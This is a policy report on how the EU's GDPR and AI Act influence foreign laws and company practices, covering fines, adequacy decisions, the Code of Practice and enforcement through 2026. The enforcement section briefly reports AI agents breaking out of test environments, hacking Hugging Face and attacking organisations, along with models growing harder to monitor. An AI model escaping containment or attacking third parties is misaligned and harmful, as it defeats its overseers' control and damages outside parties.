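The Financial Action Task Force spread anti-laundering rules by grading governments and listing those that did poorly. The European Union instead rewards some foreign governments for having data protection laws like its own. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced a 1995 directive and has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including online identifiers. Organisations need a legal basis to use this information, such as consent or a contract, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what an organisation holds about them.

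### Reach, fines and adequacy

The GDPR applies to a company with no office in Europe if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The customer's nationality does not matter. The regulation protects a Brazilian living in Lisbon who orders from a New York shop that advertises in Portugal, but not a French citizen living in New York who uses the same shop.

Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that sells €10 billion a year worldwide, €500 million of it in the EU, could be fined up to €400 million, or 80% of its yearly EU sales. The largest fine so far is €1.2 billion, against Meta, according to the reference page *International & U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*. Fines are harder to collect from a company with no presence in Europe. Regulators in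 Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, about €90 million in total, but Clearview rejects their authority over it.

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the EU. Data can flow freely to a country if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which finds that the country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without one, a company usually has to sign standard contract clauses with the recipient or get a regulator to approve binding rules for its whole group, which can take years. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) counts 16 adequacy decisions in operation and cites a study that linked them to increases in digital trade of up to 14%.

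This is the kind of conditionality the EU used with Turkey's competition law, and some governments have responded to it. South Korea amended its law in 2020 and then received an adequacy decision, according to a map of GDPR-style laws by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington.

### Japan's two sets of rules

Japan has had a data protection law since 2003. The European Commission found gaps in the law and issued an adequacy decision in January 2019 only after Japan had adopted Supplementary Rules. These rules bind Japanese companies only when they handle data transferred from the EU under that decision.

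For example, Japanese law at the time gave people no right to see or correct data that a company planned to delete within six months. The Supplementary Rules removed that exception for European data. They also added sexual orientation and trade union membership to the categories of data that need special care. If a hotel group's German branch sent its guest records to Tokyo, those guests had rights that the group's customers in Osaka lacked. Japan's rules therefore varied with the origin of the data, much as Apple's app rules varied with the location of the phone.

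In 2020 Japan amended the general law, adding duties to report data breaches and rules on pseudonymised data. It also dropped the six-month exception for everyone. This suggests that a condition for European data became the domestic rule, but Japan had already committed to reviewing the law every three years and might have made the change anyway. CEPA still rates Japan's consent requirements and enforcement below the EU's, so an adequacy decision does not mean that two laws are the same.

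### Counting the laws and measuring their likeness

Most counts of data protection laws include every such law, whether or not it resembles European law. Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* gives that total for March 2025, with an average of 5.4 countries added each year since 2020. Around the same time, the International Association of Privacy Professionals counted only 144 (Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*). The most recent inventory, a later edition of the association's directory, lists data protection frameworks in 179 of 240 jurisdictions (Simpson, *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). At Greenleaf's rate, new laws can explain only a small part of the increase from 144 to 179. The rest must come from what the association counts, and a list of 240 jurisdictions has to include territories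 as well as states.

CEPA's map tries to track the GDPR in particular. Outside the European Economic Area, it covers 38 countries plus the United States, which has no general federal privacy law, but it gives no criteria for inclusion. It lists Ukraine, which had not yet passed its GDPR-style bill, and Australia, whose approach CEPA itself contrasts with the European one, but omits many countries with data protection laws. The 38 are a rough indication of how many countries have GDPR-like laws, and nobody has an exact number.

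One way to judge how closely a foreign statute resembles European law is to look for features that began in Europe. *The European model*, from the French data protection regulator CNIL, mentions the right in Thai law to move one's data to another service and the duty to report breaches. It also cites a clause in China's 2021 law that limits transfers to less protective countries, which is close to the EU's adequacy principle.

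Another way is to compare the wording. McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, used two measures of the distance between legal texts. The first, the Jaccard distance, splits each text into short sequences of characters or words and is defined as:

distance = 1 − (sequences in both texts ÷ sequences in either text)

If two laws have 1,000 sequences each and share 400, there are 1,600 different sequences in all, and the distance is 1 − 400/1,600 = 0.75. The second measure, the cosine distance, also takes account of how often each sequence occurs. In both, 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. To give the numbers a meaning, they measured pairs of laws with a known history:

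| Texts compared | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 (known copying) | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 (known influence) | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| American and German tax provisions (unrelated) | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| **Average pair of data protection laws** | **0.75** | **0.39** |

The average pair of data protection laws is about as similar as the first American copyright act was to its British model, which indicates influence but not copying. Near-copies make up 14% of pairs when measured with a Jaccard threshold of 0.69, but 1.4% when measured with a cosine threshold of 0.2.

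McNicholas and Crum found that data protection laws were becoming more similar over time, but they resembled neighbouring countries' laws more than they converged on the GDPR. Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both let organisations process data to administer justice, which is not a separate legal basis in the GDPR. Zimbabwe accepts implied consent, which the GDPR rules out. The most similar pairs of laws were only 3.5 years apart on average, which leaves countries little time to see how a law works before copying it.

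### Do companies apply the GDPR everywhere?

None of this shows that companies changed what they do. In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf insists on the distinction between foreign legislation and company conduct, and attributes the GDPR's spread among foreign legislatures to emulation rather than to Bradford's market mechanism. Evidence for that mechanism has to come from what companies do.

In the spring of 2018 Google and Facebook rewrote their privacy policies for users everywhere, and many observers expected others to follow. The idea has an older name, the "California effect", after the assumption that carmakers build every American car to California's emission limits because making two versions costs too much. Frankenreiter, in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, tested it on the privacy policies of 696 websites, of which 357 were popular American sites and 339 were British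 or German sites included for comparison. He collected up to one version a week from November 2017 to October 2019, and for the American sites he made sure to use the text shown to American visitors.

Many American sites changed their policies around May 2018, but only a small minority gave Americans GDPR-style protection. Amazon's policies in the United States, Britain and Germany were essentially the same until 22 May 2018, when it changed only the British and German ones. WhatsApp published a new German policy and kept its 2016 policy for Americans. Envato, which sells design templates, showed everyone the same text but limited some of the rights in it to Europeans. Frankenreiter concluded that the cost of treating customers differently had mattered little. Companies that extended the protection to Americans may have wanted good publicity or a reputation for privacy. In the company's decision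 rule, S was low for most websites, and W was negative for a few.

A company's privacy policy may not match what the company does. Facebook's worldwide policy of April 2018 suggested that users would have to opt in to facial recognition, but the Federal Trade Commission alleged that it was already on by default for tens of millions of them. The allegation was part of the case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

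Studies of web trackers come closer to measuring what websites do. When a page loads, the visitor's browser usually also contacts advertising and analytics companies, which can record the visit. Christian Peukert and colleagues followed these contacts on more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied to six months after. According to Frankenreiter's summary, sites aimed at audiences outside the EU also reduced these contacts, but by much less than sites aimed at Europeans. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading sites as European visitors saw them. The number of outside companies these sites used fell by 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect, but the overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018.

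The findings of the two kinds of study may be compatible. A tracker often sits in code that a site sends to all its visitors, so removing it only for Europeans takes extra work, whereas a privacy policy can limit a right to Europeans in one sentence.

### Banners, deletion requests and the 72-hour clock

An EU directive older than the GDPR requires websites to get consent before storing most tracking files on a visitor's device. The GDPR does not mention cookie banners, but it made the test for consent stricter. People must consent by a clear action and for a specific purpose, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The company must also be able to prove that it got consent.

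A site with forty advertising partners therefore has to record which of them each visitor accepted, and tell them. In April 2018 IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, published a common system for this:

1. The site installs a consent management platform, which is software that shows the banner.
2. The platform turns the visitor's choices into a short string of characters.
3. The string travels with the site's request for an advertisement to the companies that bid to show one.
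4. Each company reads from the string whether it may use the visitor's data.

Advertising companies designed the format, and the authorities judged it afterwards. In 2022 the Belgian regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to correct the system. Two years later the Court of Justice held that the consent string can be personal data. In an earlier case the court had ruled that pre-ticked boxes do not count as valid consent. The law defines valid consent but has not prescribed a design, although regulators and courts have ruled out particular ones.

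Deletion works in a similar way. A company normally has one month to answer a request, and the GDPR leaves it to the company to find the person's records in its databases and tell others who received them. In 2018 several marketing software companies published OpenGDPR, a shared format for passing such requests between their systems. Language models make deletion harder because personal data can affect what a model generates without being stored as a record that can be looked up. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI promises reasonable efforts to correct wrong personal information in its model's answers but warns that this may not be feasible.

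The duty to report breaches comes closest to a technical setting because it has a numerical deadline. A company must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours include weekends, and incident software can start the countdown automatically. Kenya and Thailand put the same deadline in their own laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the EU's deadline to 96 hours. If the EU adopts the change, countries that copied the 72-hour deadline will keep it until their legislatures act.

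Consent software has made it cheaper for companies to treat users differently by jurisdiction. A consent platform can estimate a visitor's location from their IP address and show the banner only where the law requires it. The same product can then serve customers around the world while giving them different rights.

### What language-model companies tell their users

Tao and colleagues looked for both the GDPR and the EU AI Act in the documents of eleven language-model providers from five countries. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies, up to August 2025, and compared each version with the one before, which produced 3,463 changes at the level of sentences. (The 74 come from nine of the companies, because Google and Meta have general policies that cover much more than AI.)

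The GDPR's vocabulary appears throughout. Five providers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, name a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how and why to use data. Several replaced "personal information" with the European "personal data". Some changes followed action by a regulator. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, and a month later OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using data. xAI added a section for Europe about three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' posts for training. The study treats this timing as a correlation, not as proof that the regulators caused the changes.

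The companies' policies share vocabulary but do not give users in every region equal rights. OpenAI publishes a separate policy for Europe, and in February 2025 xAI moved its European rights into an addendum. xAI and Alibaba also seem to have taken the wording of their clauses on user feedback from Anthropic's policy, so a term can spread without any legislature or regulator.

Only Mistral, which is French, referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence about the act's influence, because its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, when the data collection ended, and they mostly concern documents other than privacy policies.

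### Regulators without money

Bhatti argues that EU-style rules are a form of "regulatory imperialism" that poorer countries adopt under economic pressure and lack the resources to apply. Kenya's regulator reported that it lacked 76% of the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. Cape Verde's regulator issued more than 1,300 authorisations for international data transfers in 2022 and no fines. Only two of the 16 EU adequacy decisions she counted went to countries in the Global South, Argentina and Uruguay. Kenya passed a GDPR-style law with EU support and still has no decision. Brazil was closer to a decision than her paper suggests, because the European Commission had published a draft in September 2025.

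Bhatti writes for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that campaigns for light regulation of data and AI. Its parent organisation's listed supporters include large American technology companies, which would gain from weaker rules abroad. Some of her evidence also doesn't fit the dates of the laws. She cites a study which found that data restrictions had cut output in South Africa and Indonesia between 2013 and 2018, but South Africa's data protection law became fully enforceable only in 2021, and Indonesia passed its law in 2022.

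In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) cite several scholars who doubt that European rules suit countries with other social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. Okolo and Raji want those countries to have a larger part in writing international rules. *A regulatory clustering of privacy laws*, a comparison of national laws by the Bavarian research institute bidt, found that Ghana and Brazil had the laws closest to the GDPR and the least intensive enforcement. It suggests that importing a foreign system makes a law harder to apply, but regulators in poorer countries may simply have less money.

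The reply is that governments had their own reasons for following the GDPR. Hennemann, Lienemann and Spirkl (2022), in *Mapping Global Data Law*, describe lawmakers, especially in the Global South, as choosing to emulate it. *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024) finds both domestic and external causes for the spread of these laws in the region. *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists* (2023) compares China, which used the GDPR as a template for its own purposes, to a spacecraft that uses a planet's gravity to speed up on its own course. Economic pressure and domestic interest can coincide, so these studies weaken the charge of imperialism more than the complaint about cost.

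Enforcement can also come late. Indonesia and Ecuador have recently set up agencies to apply laws they already had, according to Simpson. In Kenya, the civil society group Katiba Institute went to court over Worldcoin, a project that gave people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. In May 2025 the High Court ruled that the project had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, a duty under both Kenyan law and the GDPR, and ordered it to delete the Kenyan scans within seven days.

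## The EU AI Act and companies outside Europe

The companies that build language models adopted the GDPR's vocabulary, but several limited its rights to Europeans. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives these companies a similar choice about whether to apply its rules elsewhere. Some of its duties may be harder to limit to Europe than privacy rights, because they concern how a developer tests and protects a model before anyone uses it.

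### Who has to comply

The Act covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The Act also covers companies that sell nothing in the EU if people there use the output of their systems. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a credit score that a company in Lagos or Nairobi calculates and a European lender uses. A company can also take on a provider's duties by rebranding another company's system or changing it substantially.

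The Act affects other companies through contracts. A European bank may require a supplier in Cairo to keep test records, accept audits and report incidents so that the bank can satisfy its own regulator. Okoro and Radeljić note that such a clause does not make the supplier subject to the whole statute. If the supplier falls outside the Act's scope, its compliance is a de facto effect that depends on a customer's demands rather than the cost of running two versions of a product.

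### Duties on models and the Code of Practice

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Interface, a think tank, notes that providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements unless their models pose a "systemic risk".

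The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the provider can contest this. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

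A voluntary Code of Practice, not the statute, sets out how to do all this. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose a systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for judging and handling risks, evaluates each model before release and sends a report on it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The developer has between two and fifteen days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this some other way.

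As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 companies that had signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI from France. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and neither is Meta, which announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

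### Fines and dates

The Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for breaching its duties as a model provider. The GDPR's maximum is higher, at 4%. The 7% maximum often given in press articles applies only to practices the Act bans outright.

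The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed the Act's timetable when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Articles about the Act written before then, and some later ones, give the old start date of August 2026 for the rules on high-risk systems.

| Part of the Act | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
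| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models released since August 2025 | 2 August 2025 (fines since 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models released earlier | 2 August 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
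| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the date for older models. Providers of generative systems already on sale in August 2026 had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the systems' output.

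According to Legal 500, the EU postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are still missing. The rules will generally not cover systems on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2027 and does not change its design may never have to meet the requirements.

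### The first four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The unit's subject was urgent because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests.

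On 24 August the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

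On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

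Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed people who say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Officially, the Commission has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. Nobody has yet paid a fine under the Act's rules for AI models. That is not unusually slow, since the first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google, came eight months after the regulation began to apply.

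Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The agents escaped during tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. The people Bloomberg spoke to suggest that the Commission could treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption covers the incidents, the Commission would need another basis for its case, such as how the companies handled risks in models they had already released.

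Proceedings could also worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. In a letter that Uuk summarises, several organisations and researchers ask the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

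### Two forecasts from 2022

Two studies tried to predict the Act's influence on companies while it was still a draft, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the law to have a de facto effect, especially for high-risk systems sold by large American technology companies. The draft's high-risk category covered an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Within it, they thought a global effect most likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional. They also suggested that developers of foundation models (the general-purpose models on which other companies build) might follow EU rules everywhere so that their customers' products would comply by default.

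Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, from the Washington think tank, predicted a more limited effect:

- Companies would apply the rules worldwide to AI inside regulated products, because a factory saves money by making one version. The EU would not write those rules alone, however. Its standards bodies work closely with international ones, where foreign companies and governments have influence.
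- AI used in services such as hiring would change worldwide only if it was part of an international platform. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on data from users everywhere, which makes a European version hard to separate. A developer that builds a different CV-screening model for each client could follow the Act for its European clients alone.
- Websites would tell visitors everywhere that they were talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs almost nothing. Phone apps, which companies often already adapt to each country, might do so only in Europe.

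Nobody can judge the predictions about high-risk systems yet, because the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the rules to spread partly because the EU had high regulatory capacity. The delay counts against that reason, since the EU had not prepared the standards or the authorities in time. Brookings rightly stressed the importance of standards bodies, but it expected them to dilute the EU's control over the rules and did not discuss whether they might delay the law.

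Siegmann and Anderljung did better than Brookings on general-purpose models. They noted that legislators might add duties for such models, and the EU did so. Brookings analysed three parts of the draft, none of them about general-purpose models, so its forecast did not cover the duties that most directly affect the leading American developers. It is too early to judge Brookings's prediction about chatbot notices, because companies have had to give them only since August 2026.

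### Citing the Act

The widest evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data on 2,973 companies worldwide. Its best-known finding, reported in Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, is that 47% of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation called this evidence of a Brussels effect, though "not yet broad-based".

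The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies have a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cite the Act. Multiplying the published percentages gives approximate numbers:

| | Companies | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| In the data | 2,973 | 100% |
| With an AI governance framework | 386 | 13% |
| Framework and a reference to the Act | 205 | 7% |
| The same, with headquarters outside the EU | 96 | 3% |
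| The same, with headquarters in the United States | 34 | 1% |

About one company in fourteen in the data cites the Act, and about one in thirty does so from outside the EU. The share is larger in technology, where one in five American IT companies cites it.

Hajdari's article describes the non-EU companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act. But the Act can bind companies headquartered outside the EU, such as a Texas company that sells AI systems in Germany. The article attributes much of the North American interest to technology and healthcare companies with a large European business. Many of these companies may cite the Act because it applies to them, which is extraterritorial reach. To show a de facto effect, the foundation would need to know whether they treat customers in Texas the same way as customers in the EU.

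A reference to the Act is also weak evidence of compliance, since a company can mention it in an annual report merely as a legal risk it is monitoring. The non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU companies on basics such as having an AI strategy and board oversight, but this may be because larger and better-organised companies are more likely to write about such things. Checks on individual uses of AI are much rarer. Only 12.4% of all the companies require a human to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Most of these checks are not yet compulsory, so their absence is not a breach, but few companies had adopted them in advance.

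### Is AI compliance divisible?

Most American websites limited GDPR rights to Europeans because that was cheap. Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is cheaper still to divide. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, summarise his argument. Companies rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the risk assessments and disclosures that go with it. The expensive part, building the model, is already done. (The study of American websites casts doubt on the first half of this comparison, but that does not weaken the argument about AI.)

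Christoph made an exception for the most capable general-purpose models, because reducing their risks may require changing the models themselves. But he argued that EU rules could shape these models only if the EU specified the rules early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group in Kenya, took the opposite view in October 2025. According to the same summary, she argued that the safety measures in the Code of Practice all apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it.

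The disagreement is about the costs in the decision rule for companies. Suppose a developer earns €500 million in the EU and spends €20 million on documentation for the AI Office. Publishing equally detailed reports everywhere would cost another €15 million, partly because competitors and litigants could use them. Keeping a shorter version for other markets would cost €2 million. As a mitigation, the developer also removes dangerous biological data from the training material and trains the model to refuse certain requests. This costs €40 million, plus €10 million in lost sales to laboratories outside Europe. Training and testing a second model without these measures would cost €150 million.

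| Millions of euros | Documentation | Mitigation inside the model | Filter outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, profit in the EU | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| C, compliance in the EU | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| W, applying it elsewhere | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| S, keeping two versions | 2 | 150 | 3 |
| **Comply worldwide (E − C − W)** | **465** | **450** | **450** |
| **Split (E − C − S)** | **478** | **310** | **457** |

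The developer splits its documentation and applies the mitigation worldwide, so each writer could be right about a different duty. The last column complicates Iradukunda's case. Developers also reduce risk with filters, which are separate programs that check what users type and what the model answers. A developer can switch a filter off in particular countries, so S is small and splitting may be worthwhile.

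The Code's safety chapter contains some duties that have global effects and others that companies can limit to Europe. A test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks covers every copy of that model, wherever it is sold, and securing the model's files against theft protects them for everyone. But a company can limit the test report to regulators in Brussels and apply filters based on the customer's location.

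Since 2 December 2026, the Act's newest ban has prohibited companies from selling an AI system in the EU if users can foreseeably make sexual images of real people with it without their consent and the system lacks adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists the law's examples of safeguards, which include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and restricting its use. Cleaning the data changes the model for everyone, but a company could limit filters and usage restrictions to Europe.

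European documentation could still spread if other regulators accepted it. In an earlier article, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) imagines a compliance team deciding whether to write a safety report for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also use. If every regulator wants its own format, the team may have to write five reports. In the example above, four more national formats at €5 million each would raise S from 2 to 22. One European report that the other regulators accepted would then be cheaper, even at a W of 15. Christoph therefore wanted the AI Office to publish a standard template before enforcement began in August 2026. In a September briefing, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still described many of the issues most important to providers as unclear. Companies that write their own formats in the meantime may find it expensive to merge them later.

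### Withheld products and the developers' own rules

A company can also keep individual products out of the EU. In May 2023 Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in 180 countries, but not in the EU. It added the EU in July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its new AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, and it released them on European iPhones the following spring. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 without the EU or Britain, and both got it about two months later.

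In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming models that handle images as well as text in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 3.2 that September withheld rights to those models from people living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still use the text-only models. Reports at the time linked the decision to the GDPR and the use of Europeans' posts for training, not to the AI Act.

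The Act's rules for AI models began to apply only in August 2025, so none of these cases tests them. The cases do show that companies can easily exclude Europe with a list of permitted countries or a clause in a licence. Most of the exclusions ended within a year, which suggests the companies did not want to give up the European market.

Companies have also limited some filters to particular places. In January 2026, after a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, the social network X stopped its Grok account from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing. It applied this restriction to all users worldwide, but said it would block the generation of images of real people in underwear or bikinis only in places where that is illegal.

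The developers' safety frameworks are evidence to the contrary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each called for stronger safeguards when a model had a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, wherever the customer lived. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters against requests for help with such weapons and did not limit them to particular countries. S must have been low, since a filter is easy to switch off by country. Anthropic probably didn't limit the filters because W was low or negative, since a developer whose model helps to cause a mass killing would suffer for it wherever the attacker lived.

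This conduct fits Iradukunda's conclusion that safety measures apply worldwide, but the EU did not cause the conduct. All three frameworks predate both the Code and the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such documents. The Code turned an existing practice of the leading developers into a way of complying with European law, much as the charger directive adopted a connector that engineers had already designed. Developers also write separate documents for separate laws. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own policy, as Christoph's argument about paperwork would predict.

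The Code does add duties to the frameworks. Signatories must now send reports to a regulator, meet deadlines for reporting incidents and use outside experts to test their most capable models. A signatory that drops its framework must also show the Commission another way of complying. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted when the Code appeared that it would push developers toward safer practices. If the EU has changed how developers work outside Europe, the change is most likely to be in outside testing, because a test covers the model in every market. According to ECO, the Commission's first requests asked companies how they used outside experts and how they monitored their models after release.

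## The EU AI Act and foreign legislatures

Foreign legislatures copied the GDPR more readily than companies applied it to customers outside Europe. Legislatures have been slower to copy the AI Act. More than two years after it came into force, few countries have passed a comparable law, and most of what other governments have written about general-purpose AI is not binding.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

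The widest evidence comes from the August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and so have to govern models built elsewhere. They include the EU itself, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. The paper excludes military uses, as well as the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

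The researchers looked for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas:

- assessing risks that could disrupt a whole sector or cause very serious harm
- testing models and checking what developers claim about them
- banning particular uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

The researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction with the same set of terms, copied out every relevant provision and recorded its legal force. If a completed search of an area found nothing, they entered a "confirmed absence". Other surveys leave a blank, which could also mean that nobody looked. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The data run to 30 July 2026 and contain 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, from 101 laws, bills, guidelines and strategies.

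Sixteen jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas. (The paper's conclusion gives fifteen, apparently because Germany's own rules cover only two areas and the rest come from EU law.) But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Testing is an example. The EU requires developers to test models that pose a systemic risk, and it can fine those that don't. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit. Singapore publishes testing tools that nobody has to use, and Japan asks for tests when its government buys generative AI. All four have a policy on testing, but a developer that refuses to test its model breaks the law only in the EU.

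Six of the 136 provisions on testing and verification are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer, but this is an overstatement, because one of the two provisions is Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

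The paper's categories come partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against generalising from their twenty jurisdictions, which they did not choose at random. They studied legal texts rather than behaviour. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's non-binding rules may have more effect than their legal form suggests.

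The paper reports that the Act's category of high-risk uses has spread further than its rules for models, though it does not try to show which rules came from the EU. No other jurisdiction in the sample has adopted the term "general-purpose AI model".

### South Korea, Brazil and Chile

South Korea has passed a law that uses parts of the Act, while Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that follow it more closely.

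| | Borrowed from the Act | Dropped or changed | Binding now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: framework act, 2024 | Extra duties for sensitive uses and for models trained with the most computing power | No bans on whole uses, no compulsory outside checks, low fines, a higher computing threshold | Yes, but the ministry is deferring most fines |
| Brazil: bill 2338/2023 | Levels of risk, bans, duties on providers | Stronger emphasis on individual rights; some high-risk rules weakened | No |
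| Chile: bill of May 2024 | Most of the structure, including bans | No duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI | No |

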